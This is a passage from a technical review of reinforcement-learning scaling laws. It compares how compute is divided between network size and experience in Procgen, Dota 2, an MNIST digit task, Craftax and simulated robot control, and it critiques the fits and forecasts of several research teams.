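| Three Procgen games | PPG | 19,000 to 10 million | 200 million | 3 |
| Dota 2, one against one | PPO | 512 to 134 million | 14 to 83 billion | 1 |
| Digit task | PPO | 62,000 to 32 million | 34 million | 20 |

(An interaction is one step in which the agent observes and acts. The Procgen sizes are for networks that varied in width.)

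Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In Starpilot, a side-scrolling game, the player shoots enemies in the sky and dodges their fire. In CoinRun, the player must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far end of the level. In FruitBot, the player steers a robot through gaps in walls to collect fruit. Dota 2 is a team battle game, which the researchers reduced to one player a side to save compute. In the digit task, which is hardly a game, the agent sees a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, at each step and earns a reward of 1 for naming it correctly.

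### Why a score need not rise smoothly

Starpilot awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues observed that an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The average score therefore climbs unevenly during training, and a formula fitted to it would reflect the scoring rules as much as the agent's learning.

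They solved this by measuring performance in units of compute. For a family of networks that differ in size but train in the same way, an agent's intrinsic performance is the least training compute any network in the family needs to reach that agent's average score.

Suppose an agent needs at least 10¹⁶ FLOPs of training compute to average 20 points in some game. Every agent that averages 20 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, including one that used 4 × 10¹⁶ because its network was too large or too small. Doubling every score would not change any agent's intrinsic performance, because the definition uses scores only to rank agents.

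### A power law in size and experience

With performance measured this way, the learning curves for networks of all sizes roughly follow one formula. For a network with N parameters after E interactions, intrinsic performance I satisfies

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

The first term is the shortfall due to limited size and the second is the shortfall due to limited experience. If training goes on for long enough, the second term vanishes and only a larger network can help. (The α_N here is not the size exponent of the board-game studies. For fully trained networks, I grows as N to the power α_N/β.)

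The formula also determines how to divide a compute budget. Choose units so that compute is C = N·E, and replace E with C/N:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c·N/C)^α_E

For a fixed budget, a larger network shrinks the first term but raises the second, because it leaves compute for fewer interactions. The total is smallest where the two effects balance:

α_N · (N_c/N)^α_N = α_E · (E_c·N/C)^α_E

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives N^(α_N + α_E) ∝ C^α_E, so the best network size grows as

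N ∝ C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E))

For Starpilot's hard mode, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, so the allocation exponent is 0.54. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.5 times as large and trains on about 2.9 times as many interactions.

Neumann and Gros had to assume that stopping training early reduces the strength of networks of every size by the same fraction, but here this follows from the formula. In Starpilot's hard mode, the most efficient way to use any compute budget is to stop training when the network reaches about 8% of the intrinsic performance it would eventually reach. With unlimited training, the same network would play as well as the best agent that can be trained with about 12 times the budget.

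The derivation ignores the compute needed to run the game. Hilton and colleagues extended it to include that compute and found that it's usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than the game does. The exponent stays the same once the network accounts for most of the compute, but a fit to very small compute budgets could give a misleading slope.

### What is true by definition

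The best agent for a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, whatever the game and however well the agent plays. The frontier of intrinsic performance against compute is therefore always a straight line with an exponent of 1. This exponent doesn't measure how quickly agents improve, so it isn't comparable to the 0.55 of Connect Four or the 1.28 of Hex. Zheng and colleagues point out that intrinsic performance can't be used to predict how well a larger run will play.

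The shape of the learning curves away from the frontier is an empirical finding. Hilton and colleagues estimated the conversion from score to intrinsic performance together with the constants in the formula, and required only that a higher score never convert to a lower performance. This leaves the fit a lot of freedom, but the same conversion has to work for every network size at every stage of training, and only three of the constants can vary. Such a conversion need not exist, but the fits were close in all three kinds of task once the researchers excluded the start of training.

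The chart of the best network size gives less independent support for a power law than it appears to. Hilton and colleagues note that the plotted points come from the fitted formula, so they lie exactly on the line however good or bad the fit is. Neumann and Gros had at least compared their predicted slope with the sizes of the agents on the frontier.

### Two scores that rise regularly

Some tasks do have a score that follows a simple law, which Hilton and colleagues call a natural performance metric. They found two.

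In CoinRun, the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power of compute along the frontier. The exponent is 0.48 in easy mode and 0.40 in hard mode, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by about 3.0 and 2.5, respectively. (Judging by its table of fitted constants, the paper's main text swaps these two exponents.) If we treat a level as an opponent that the agent beats or loses to, these exponents are like the compute exponents for playing strength, and a little below the 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. The comparison is loose, because CoinRun levels vary in difficulty and the fit leaves out early agents that failed more than half as often as they succeeded.

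For Dota 2 the metric is TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. In the simplest fit, ten times the compute adds about 5.3 points, but this fit departs from the data at the highest ratings. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their family of networks has a maximum attainable rating. Two formulas that include such a maximum put it at 35 and 54 points, so its value is very uncertain.

Fitting the failure ratio instead of intrinsic performance raised CoinRun's allocation exponent from 0.46 to 0.53 in easy mode and from 0.43 to 0.48 in hard mode. In principle, the choice of metric shouldn't affect the best network size, because any sensible metric ranks the agents in the same order. Since the fitting method alone can shift the exponent this much, similarly small differences between games may not be meaningful.

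### How far the allocation exponents move

The allocation exponent was about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digit task. In Procgen it depended on the game, the difficulty mode and whether the networks grew in width or depth.

| Game | Width, easy | Width, hard | Depth, easy | Depth, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Starpilot | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
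| FruitBot | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

With ten times the compute, the best network is 2.5 times as large if the exponent is 0.40 and 6.3 times as large if it is 0.80.

Difficulty had no consistent effect on the exponent, which is sometimes higher in easy mode and sometimes lower, even though Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, designed easy mode to need about an eighth of the training resources. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when an agent can get a near-perfect score with little compute, even if the last few points take much more. Intrinsic performance does not depend on how many points each improvement earns. They also thought that the two modes of a game tended to resemble each other more than they resembled other games, because the modes look alike on screen. The allocation exponents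 support this only weakly, since CoinRun's hard mode is closer to FruitBot's hard mode than to its own easy mode.

Of the three games, Starpilot has the highest exponents when networks grow wider and the lowest when they grow deeper. The depth results are noisier because they come from fewer network sizes, but they suggest that the exponent doesn't depend only on the game.

Random seeds added further uncertainty. Hilton and colleagues refitted the Procgen constants to each seed separately to show the variation, and they list noisy learning curves among their main limitations, even though they had picked three of the steadier Procgen games. The Dota 2 figure comes from a single seed, so its variation across seeds is unknown.

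The fitted exponents also depend on which part of training is included. In the digit task, the researchers divided training into three periods, each covering an eightfold increase in interactions. The experience exponent, α_E, was much lower in the first two periods than in the last, especially for short horizons (defined below). For the shortest horizon, the late-period values α_N = 0.263 and α_E = 1.05 give an allocation exponent of 0.80. Halving α_E alone would reduce it to 0.67. The late period is the best one to use because learning curves reach the compute frontier only then, and fits to earlier data have to extrapolate to it. For Procgen, leaving out the first 3 million of the 200 million interactions was enough for a good fit.

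Hilton and colleagues found that the main influence on the exponents α_N and α_E was whether the task was Procgen, Dota 2 or digits. They attribute this to the many experimental details that runs within each group shared. The groups differed in network type, learning method and tuning. For example, they tuned the learning rate separately for each network size in Dota 2, but for the other tasks they tuned it at one size and used a rule to set it for the rest. So we can't conclude from similar exponents that the games themselves are similar.

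### Rewards from further ahead

The digit task was useful because it let the researchers change how far ahead the learning method looks without changing the task. Policy gradient methods usually credit an action with later rewards too, multiplying a reward *k* steps later by γ^k, where γ is the discount rate. Hilton and colleagues set

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

and varied the horizon length *h* from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. At h = 256, a reward 100 steps later still counts for 46% of its value.

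Naming a digit has no effect on which digits come next, so later rewards tell the agent nothing about whether its answer was right. They only add noise, and the variance of that noise is proportional to h + 1/h − 2. It is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in a straight line for large h. The training signal has some variance of its own even without this noise, so its total variance is a constant plus a part that grows with the horizon. Averaging over twice as many samples cancels a doubling of the variance, and the number of interactions needed to reach a given level of performance should therefore be

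E ≈ a + b·h

where *a* and *b* depend on the network and the target.

The researchers tested this by counting the interactions needed to identify 99% of digits correctly. The results followed the formula closely for most networks, but less well for large networks and short horizons. Lengthening the shortest horizons even reduced the number of interactions needed, which they took as a sign that some setting was poorly tuned.

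Once b·h is much larger than *a*, doubling the horizon doubles the compute at which each network size is best, which changes the coefficient of the allocation law but not its exponent. As expected, the main effect in the experiment was a shift towards more compute, but the exponent also fell from 0.80 at the shortest horizon to 0.66 at the longest. Hilton and colleagues think that at least part of this fall is a measurement error. At long horizons, the larger networks had not trained for long enough to reach the frontier, so the true exponents are probably higher than the fitted ones.

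These results bear on the biological anchors method, Ajeya Cotra's framework for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. The method estimates the required model size by comparison with the human brain, then uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to train a model of that size. It multiplies the amount of training data by the effective horizon length. The digit task suggests that data needs grow in proportion to the explicit horizon only when the part that doesn't depend on the horizon is negligible. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether it is negligible in realistic tasks.

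### A 2,000-fold gap between tasks

At the shortest horizon, the digit task has nearly the same allocation exponent as Dota 2 (0.80 against 0.76) but a very different coefficient. According to the fitted equations, a network of 100,000 parameters is the best size for a compute budget of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs in the digit task and about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ in Dota 2, roughly 2,000 times as much. Hilton and colleagues consider this gap too large to be due only to the limitations of their experiments.

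They suggest that a longer horizon, in a broad sense, is a plausible cause. In Dota 2 an action may be rewarded long after the agent takes it, and the delay may grow as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. This is reasonable, but the digit task shows only a small part of the effect. By the same fitted equations, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplies the compute by about 2.5 for a 100,000-parameter network and by nearly 5 for a million-parameter network. The task also leaves out exploration, which could account for much of the difference in a real game.

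Part of the variation in coefficients comes from how researchers measure model size. When Hilton and colleagues compared deeper Procgen networks with wider ones, the results were much more alike with size measured in FLOPs per forward pass (one run of the network) than in parameters. By parameter count, the best deep networks seemed far smaller for the same compute, but that count excluded the deep networks' final layer, which would have contributed 16% to 90% of the parameters and at most 2% of the FLOPs.

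The same change of units affects comparisons between tasks. The table gives the best network for a budget of 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, calculated from the fitted equations and the paper's compute counts. The language-model row extrapolates a published law to a budget well below those used to fit it.

| Task | Best number of parameters | FLOPs per forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Digit task, horizon 1 | 10 million | 49 million |
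| Language modelling | 8 million | 17 million |
| Starpilot, hard mode | 115,000 | 11 million |
| Dota 2 | 24,000 | 49,000 |

The best Starpilot network has about 70 times fewer parameters than the best language model, but it uses more than half as many FLOPs per forward pass because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times. The Dota 2 network is far smaller than the others on both measures, although its counts leave out the layers that process the game's inputs.

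The Procgen results suggest that FLOPs per forward pass is the better measure when architectures differ so much. This weakens Neumann and Gros's argument that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small.

### Might the exponent be 0.5 everywhere?

Hilton and colleagues conjecture that the allocation exponent might be about 0.5 in every domain if measured carefully enough. One reason is that estimates for language models fell from 0.73 to about 0.50 when later researchers measured them more carefully, and Hilton and colleagues used a method closer to the earlier one.

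The other reason is theoretical. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat a trained network as dividing the space of possible inputs into small regions and predicting separately in each. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters or 2^d times as much data. Error then falls at the same rate with either one, provided the other is plentiful. Equal exponents, α_N = α_E, would make the allocation exponent one half. But the theory assumes a fixed set of inputs and correct answers that vary smoothly, while a game-playing agent's data change as it learns.

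Hilton and colleagues regard their evidence as inconclusive. They took snapshots from single long runs, but measuring an exponent accurately may require a separate run for each compute budget, each with its own learning-rate schedule. Some networks weren't trained long enough to reach the frontier. They also didn't search for the best combination of width and depth, and the learning curves were noisy. They advise against drawing conclusions that depend on the exact exponents.

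No single correction would bring all their results to 0.5, because the width exponents for CoinRun and FruitBot would have to rise while those for Dota 2 and the digit task would have to fall. Too little training at long horizons, the only error whose direction they identified, makes the digit exponents too low, so fixing it would move them further from 0.5. Better learning-rate schedules might still lower them, as they did for language models. For Starpilot, the width experiments gave exponents of 0.54 and 0.65, but Zheng and colleagues later found 0.44 using a different algorithm and separate runs for each budget.

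## Starpilot and Craftax: predictions tested at larger scale

The figure of 0.44 for Starpilot comes from an October 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to use small training runs to predict how well an agent would play after a large one, how big its network should be and which hyperparameters to use. For each prediction, they fitted a law at small budgets and tested it at a larger one.

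### Two games and a simple algorithm

The agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. Unlike PPO, it doesn't limit how much one round of training can change the action probabilities.

Craftax, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues describe in *Craftax* (2024), is a survival game that is longer and more varied than Starpilot. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights and descends through nine randomly generated floors. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 65 achievements. In early trials every achievement was worth one point, but agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay away. Matthews and colleagues therefore raised the harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8 points, for a maximum score of 226. The change was sensible, but it makes the curve of score against compute depend partly on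 point values the designers chose.

### Settings first, then network size

In the first stage, Zheng and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate at up to seven budgets between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At each budget they tried every combination of seven batch sizes, seven learning rates and four network sizes, with several random seeds. Chance can determine which combination performs best, so they redrew the seeds 1,000 times and fitted power laws to the best combinations from all the redraws.

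Scaling laws fitted to budgets of up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs predicted good settings at 10¹⁷ FLOPs. In Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best settings in the grid scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the highest of the grid's 49 noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

In the second stage, the researchers used the settings from these laws and varied the network's width at six compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. They tested 39 combinations of network size and budget in Starpilot and 56 in Craftax, each with ten seeds. At each budget, they fitted a parabola whose peak gave the best size and rating. They fitted the final laws to the five smaller budgets and kept 10¹⁸ for testing.

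| Fitted law | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size exponent | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Learning rate exponent | −0.023 | −0.082 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Elo slope | 241 | 224 |

A network's size here is the number of FLOPs used on each frame (one observation) during training, so total compute is size times the number of frames. In both games, with ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

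The allocation laws for the two games have the same exponent but different coefficients. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the best Starpilot network uses 14 times as many FLOPs per frame as the best Craftax network, and trains on about 2.7 billion frames, compared with 38 billion for the Craftax network. The batch-size laws differ in their exponents as well. The best batch in Craftax is more than four times as large as in Starpilot at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, but only about 1.3 times as large at 10¹⁹.

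### A learning-rate exponent that changes sign

Zheng and colleagues write that the best learning rate in Craftax rises slightly with compute, which they say contradicts the common wisdom. But their list of fitted constants gives an exponent of −0.082, which means the learning rate falls as compute increases. The first result comes from a fit to compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, with 10¹⁷ held out for testing. The listed exponent comes from a second fit that included the 10¹⁷ results, which changed the sign.

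The later runs used the second fit. In Craftax the learning rate fell from about 0.00087 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 0.00049 at 10¹⁹.

The learning-rate trend is so shallow that adding one more compute budget to the fit could easily reverse it. From 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the second fit lowers the learning rate by 38%, which is less than one and a half steps on the search grid. The successful test at 10¹⁷ is therefore good evidence that the learning rate hardly needs to change over a tenfold increase in compute, but weak evidence about whether it should rise or fall over several orders of magnitude.

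### Elo without an opponent

Agents in these games don't play against each other, so Zheng and colleagues constructed matches from their scores. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game ("levels"), and every agent played all of them. Each level counts as a match between any two agents. The higher score wins, and a tie gives each agent half a win. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the resulting win rates, as in a board game, and then subtracted the rating of a random player from each agent's rating.

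Suppose agent A scores 30, 12 and 8 on three levels, while agent B scores 10, 13 and 8. A's average is 16.7 and B's is 10.3, but their ratings are equal because each won one level, they tied on the third, and the margin of victory doesn't count. Doubling every score would therefore not change the ratings, but changing the value of a single achievement could change who wins a level.

According to the fitted lines, an agent with ten times its rival's compute wins on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax, counting ties as half a win. The agents sample their actions at random, so each result depends partly on luck, which moves win rates towards 50%. Two games could therefore have different slopes only because luck matters more in one of them.

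The zero point, random play, is less certain than the slope. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the smallest budget in the size sweep, the Craftax line is about 1,370 points above random play, so a random player would on average win less than one level in 1,024. The height of the whole line and the gap of about 890 points between the two games' lines at 10¹⁸ FLOPs therefore depend on a few results. The slope depends on much closer matches between trained agents.

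Elo was still a better quantity to extrapolate than the mean score. When Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to the mean score, the Starpilot line fit the results at small budgets well but gave a poor forecast for 10¹⁸. The Craftax line did not fit even the small-budget results, and its forecast was far off. They acknowledge, however, that you can't tell from an Elo rating what the agent will achieve in the game.

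### Forecasts at 10 and 100 times the compute

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best size at 10¹⁸, forecast (million FLOPs per frame) | 485 | 27.3 |
| Best size at 10¹⁸, measured | 369 | 26.5 |
| Elo at 10¹⁸, forecast | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Elo at 10¹⁸, best size | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Elo at 10¹⁸, forecast size | 1,103 | 2,063 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹, forecast | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹, forecast size | 1,312 | 2,186 |

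The forecasts were good at ten times the largest fitted budget. The Starpilot law overestimated the best network size by 31%, but the network of the forecast size scored only 8 Elo points below the peak, because performance changes little near the peak of the parabola. The Craftax law was off by only 3%, yet the network of the forecast size scored 25 points below the peak. A 3% error in size can hardly explain that gap, so it is probably mostly noise and gives a rough idea of how far off any single measurement can be.

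Agents scored about 41 Elo points below the forecast in Starpilot and about 45 above it in Craftax. Adding the 10¹⁸ results to the ordinary least squares fits would change the slope from 241 to about 229 for Starpilot and from 224 to about 237 for Craftax. Craftax would then have the steeper slope, so the original difference between the two games is probably not meaningful.

The runs at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 100 times the largest budget used in the fit, scored 80 points below the forecast in Starpilot and 81 below it in Craftax. An agent that met the forecast would have beaten the actual one on about 61% of levels. Each run performed as well as the fitted line predicts for less than half its compute.

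Agents in both games finished about 80 points below the predicted line, but in Craftax the last tenfold increase in compute fell much further short of its expected gain. In Starpilot, the agents were already 41 points below the line at 10¹⁸, and the shortfall grew steadily. The last increase still added 202 of the expected 241 points. In Craftax, the agents went from 45 points above the line to 81 below it. They gained 98 of the expected 224 points, equivalent to a compute exponent of about 0.25 instead of 0.56. A forecast of no improvement after 10¹⁸ for Craftax would have missed by 98 points, not much worse than the scaling law's miss of 81.

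These figures compare the best network size found by search at a budget of 10¹⁸ with the only size trained at 10¹⁹, which was the one the law recommended. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues had tried ten sizes at the smaller budget. A fairer comparison uses the law's recommended size at both budgets, and gives gains of 123 points in Craftax and 210 in Starpilot. The Craftax gain is still little more than half of what the law predicts.

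The batch size and learning rate at 10¹⁹ FLOPs were also extrapolated, from data two orders of magnitude lower in compute. If either was poor, better settings would bring the result closer to the line. Nobody searched for better settings at 10¹⁹ because of the compute required. The grid at 10¹⁷, with 196 combinations and five seeds each, took about 10²⁰ FLOPs per game, as much as all ten runs at 10¹⁹. The same grid at 10¹⁹ would take 100 times more.

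The Craftax frontier may have started to flatten, or the largest run may have had the wrong settings. One configuration isn't enough to tell which. The agents earned only 54.0% of the maximum score, so they weren't held back by the game's scoring limit.

That score was still far above the previous best published result of 20.6%, which came from an agent trained on 4 billion frames rather than 135 billion. More frames don't guarantee such gains, though. When Matthews and colleagues extended a PPO run from 1 billion frames to 10 billion, the agent barely improved.

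### When the smaller network pulled ahead

Craftax also produced a reversal at low budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes and found that the larger one was better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Unlike the reversal in Oware, this one disappeared with more compute, but a forecaster with results from only the first two budgets would have concluded that the best network shrinks as compute grows.

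Their explanation starts with the game's rules, which on most floors require the agent to defeat at least eight enemies before it can go down to the next. For example, it must kill eight orcs to leave the first dungeon floor (*SCALAR*, 2026). The exception is the starting floor, where fighting is optional and the way down to the dungeon is always open. But stone surrounds the entrance, so agents learn to fight before they learn to get in.

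The success rates for individual achievements follow this order. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of both sizes seldom entered the dungeon and improved mainly by fighting better. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents reused the capacity they had devoted to fighting. If an agent swaps one skill for another, it doesn't need a larger network, and a smaller one has the advantage of training on more frames for the same compute.

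### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues connect this to a problem in reinforcement learning that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in *Ray Interference* (2019). It arises when skills share parameters, so improving one can damage another, and the agent also generates its own training data, so it learns little about skills it rarely uses successfully.

The smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. Let *p* and *q* be the agent's chances of choosing correctly in the first and second situations. One shared parameter favours the same action in both, so learning one answer works against the other. For small training steps, *p* changes at the rate

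2[p(1 − p)]² − p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

and the formula for *q* is the same with the letters exchanged. The first term is what the agent learns from its own successes in that situation, and the second is the interference.

If an agent starts out weak in the first situation (*p* = 0.1) and middling in the second (*q* = 0.5), *p* initially falls at a rate of about 0.006 while *q* rises at about 0.10. *p* stops falling at about 0.08, when *q* has reached about 0.8. But even without interference, *p* would improve from there at a rate of only about 0.011, compared with 0.125 at *p* = 0.5. Total performance therefore plateaus, rising only slowly until the agent has built up enough successes in the first situation. The plateau is flatter if the agent starts out weaker in that situation.

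The plateau disappears if either ingredient is missing. If each situation has its own parameters, the skills don't compete. With supervised learning, the agent receives the correct answer whether or not it would have chosen it, so even a weak skill gets a strong training signal. With both ingredients and eight skills, Schaul and colleagues saw staircase-shaped learning curves, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer.

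The effect also appears outside toy problems and games. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a language model on 256 hard mathematics problems, with and without 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then stalled and ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

It is less certain that this happened in Craftax. Matthews and colleagues had seen a similar decline with PPO: agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, and the strongest agents defeated the fewest. They explained that zombies live only on the starting floor, so an agent that leaves early gives up an easy reward for more valuable ones underground. This explanation requires no competition inside the network, and an agent with unlimited capacity might well make the same choice.

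Schaul and colleagues proposed experiments that could separate these explanations, such as training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data, or making the training data depend less on the agent's current behaviour. Zheng and colleagues report no such tests. They write in their analysis that the pattern "resembles" Ray interference, but in their conclusion they call it a "discovery of Ray interference", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The theory also doesn't predict that a smaller network should do better. A larger one might even have less interference, because it has more room to keep the skills apart. To explain the smaller network's advantage, Zheng and colleagues have to assume that swapping skills takes no extra capacity.

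### Can one law cover every game?

Zheng and colleagues use this reversal to argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. The best network size depends on which skills an agent learns and in what order, and both depend on the rules, the rewards and the algorithm. A game could be built to reward a change of strategy at almost any point, and the best size need not grow smoothly through every such change.

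This is hard to dispute in principle, but the only evidence for it is one crossing and recrossing between two network sizes. That happened below the compute budgets they used to fit the allocation and Elo laws, and because of it they left 10¹⁴ FLOPs out of the Craftax hyperparameter fits. Above 10¹⁵ FLOPs, a straight line described Craftax well across two orders of magnitude of compute.

More reversals are possible, though, because the agent must fight again below the first dungeon entrance, and each deeper floor brings new enemies and requires new skills. The small gain between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs might be another such transition, but there is no way to tell with only one network size at the largest budget.

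### Two algorithms on Starpilot

Starpilot is the one game here for which two teams have measured an allocation exponent with different algorithms.

| | Hilton and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPG | A2C |
| Measure of size | parameters | FLOPs per frame |
| Evidence at each budget | snapshots from longer runs | separate runs |
| Learning rate | tuned at one size, then scaled by a rule | forecast from compute |
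| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Allocation exponent, varying width | 0.65 (easy), 0.54 (hard) | 0.44 |

Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the best network grows 20-fold at an exponent of 0.65, 12-fold at 0.54 and 7.6-fold at 0.44.

The different measures of size explain very little of this. When Hilton and colleagues varied the width of their networks, the FLOPs per interaction rose in proportion to the number of parameters, so both measures give the same exponent. They left the first layer out of their count, and its FLOPs grow more slowly with width than those of the other layers. If Zheng and colleagues counted it, that would lower their exponent by only about 0.02.

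The measures do affect the coefficient, because FLOPs per frame also depends on how often the algorithm reuses each frame. PPG runs nine forward and seven backward passes on each frame. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 23 forward passes. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the fitted PPG laws imply a best network size of about 40 million FLOPs per forward pass in hard mode and 70 million in easy mode. If A2C spends the equivalent of three or four forward passes on each frame, its best size is between 44 and 59 million. The best network size at that budget is therefore roughly the same for both algorithms, but the rate at which it grows with compute differs.

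Measurement error could explain some of the disagreement. The exponent fell when researchers measured it with separate runs, as it did for language models. But it fell below the conjectured universal value of 0.5, and adding the 10¹⁸ result to the fit would lower it further, to about 0.41. The second team changed both the algorithm and the measurement method, so the gap can't be attributed to either change alone.

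## Robot control and language models: what the training recipe changes

Researchers in robot control and language modelling have varied the training recipe more systematically than the Starpilot studies did. Some train simulated robots and vary how often the agent learns from each piece of experience. Others train language models to solve problems and change one part of the recipe at a time.

### Learning from a later prediction

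The robot studies use value-based methods, which train a network Q(s, a) to predict how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high predicted reward. Policy gradient methods, like those used on Procgen and Craftax, instead adjust the probability of each action directly.

The network improves through temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares each prediction with one made a step later. If the action brings reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, where the agent would choose action *a′*, training reduces the squared TD error

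(r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here γ is the discount rate and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 50 points of future reward. The robot acts and earns 1 point, and from the new state the network predicts 51 points. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 51 = 51.49, so the first prediction was 1.49 too low. The agent can learn this way without waiting for the final outcome, but the targets are only as accurate as the network that produces them, and they change as the network learns.

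Past experience stays in a replay buffer, so the network can train on it repeatedly. The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of training updates per step the agent takes in its environment. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each step but uses more compute. It also risks overfitting the network to old experience and reducing its plasticity, the ability to fit new targets later in training.

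### Trading experience for compute

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, fitted scaling laws to three value-based algorithms. SAC is a standard method, BRO uses a larger and more heavily regularized network, and PQL is designed for simulators that run many robots in parallel. Their main law fixes a target score and gives the number of environment steps D needed to reach it:

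D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

More updates per step reduce the second term, but they cannot bring the requirement below D_min. The best batch size and learning rate also follow power laws in σ.

| | BRO | SAC | PQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | DeepMind Control | OpenAI Gym | Isaac Gym |
| Tasks | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Network parameters | 4.9 million | 150,000 | 2 million |
| Data exponent, α | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
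| Batch size exponent | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.68, above a fixed minimum |
| Learning rate exponent | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.26, above a fixed minimum |

Each update takes about 10 FLOPs per parameter for every sample in the batch, so total compute is

C = 10 · N · B · σ · D

where N is the number of parameters and B the batch size. By the fitted constants, raising σ from 1 to 8 cuts the experience BRO needs by 28% and multiplies its compute by 2.2. For SAC, the same change cuts experience by 55% and multiplies compute by 1.8. So SAC gets a much better deal from reuse, even though the two data exponents are almost the same. The difference comes from the coefficient β.

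Like Hilton and colleagues' intrinsic performance, the law measures the resources needed to reach a given score, so it requires no assumption about how the score should rise. None of these exponents describes how performance grows with compute.

A rule for choosing batch size may not carry over from one algorithm to another. Rybkin and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale, which Jones had used to set his batch size in Hex, and found that it had little correlation with the best batch size for TD learning. The best batch size and the best learning rate were also almost uncorrelated, but both fell as σ rose. The researchers' explanation is that smaller batches reduce overfitting by limiting how often the network sees the same sample, while lower learning rates help preserve plasticity.

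### How far the robot laws predict

For each simulator, Rybkin and colleagues fitted the best σ as a function of a combined budget for compute and experience, leaving out the two largest budgets. On OpenAI Gym, they also fitted the data law without the two most extreme values at one end of the range of σ, and extended their hyperparameter rules from σ values of 1–8 to 0.5 and 16. Their charts show close agreement, but they give no error figures. They tested the hyperparameter rules only a factor of two beyond the fitted values of σ, and the data law only a factor of four beyond them. These are much shorter extrapolations than the tenfold and hundredfold ones in Starpilot and Craftax.

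In all three simulators, the best number of updates per step falls as the budget grows. With an exponent of −0.53, it falls by a factor of about 3.4 when the budget grows tenfold. The published formulas for DeepMind Control and OpenAI Gym are identical, including the multiplier, although one network is 33 times the size of the other. The match may be a copying error, so it is not reliable evidence of a universal exponent.

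Each algorithm also ran on its own simulator, so the experiment shows that a similar kind of law fits three pairings of algorithm and environment. It does not show the effect of replacing SAC with BRO on the same robot.

### Shared slopes and separate coefficients

Rybkin and colleagues fitted one slope for batch size and one for learning rate across all the tasks in DeepMind Control, with a separate coefficient for each task, and did the same for OpenAI Gym. Sharing slopes makes good statistical sense when the sweeps are coarse, but the shared slopes are then an assumption rather than a finding, as is Jones's single slope for seven Hex boards.

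The coefficients vary a lot between tasks. At one update per step, the recommended batch in DeepMind Control ranges from 128 samples for the dog-stand task to 608 for finger-spin. In OpenAI Gym, the learning-rate coefficient is 14 times as high for the running robot HalfCheetah as for the four-legged Ant. Someone starting on a new task can perhaps reuse the slope, but still needs some runs on that task to find the coefficient.

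### Dividing compute between size and updates

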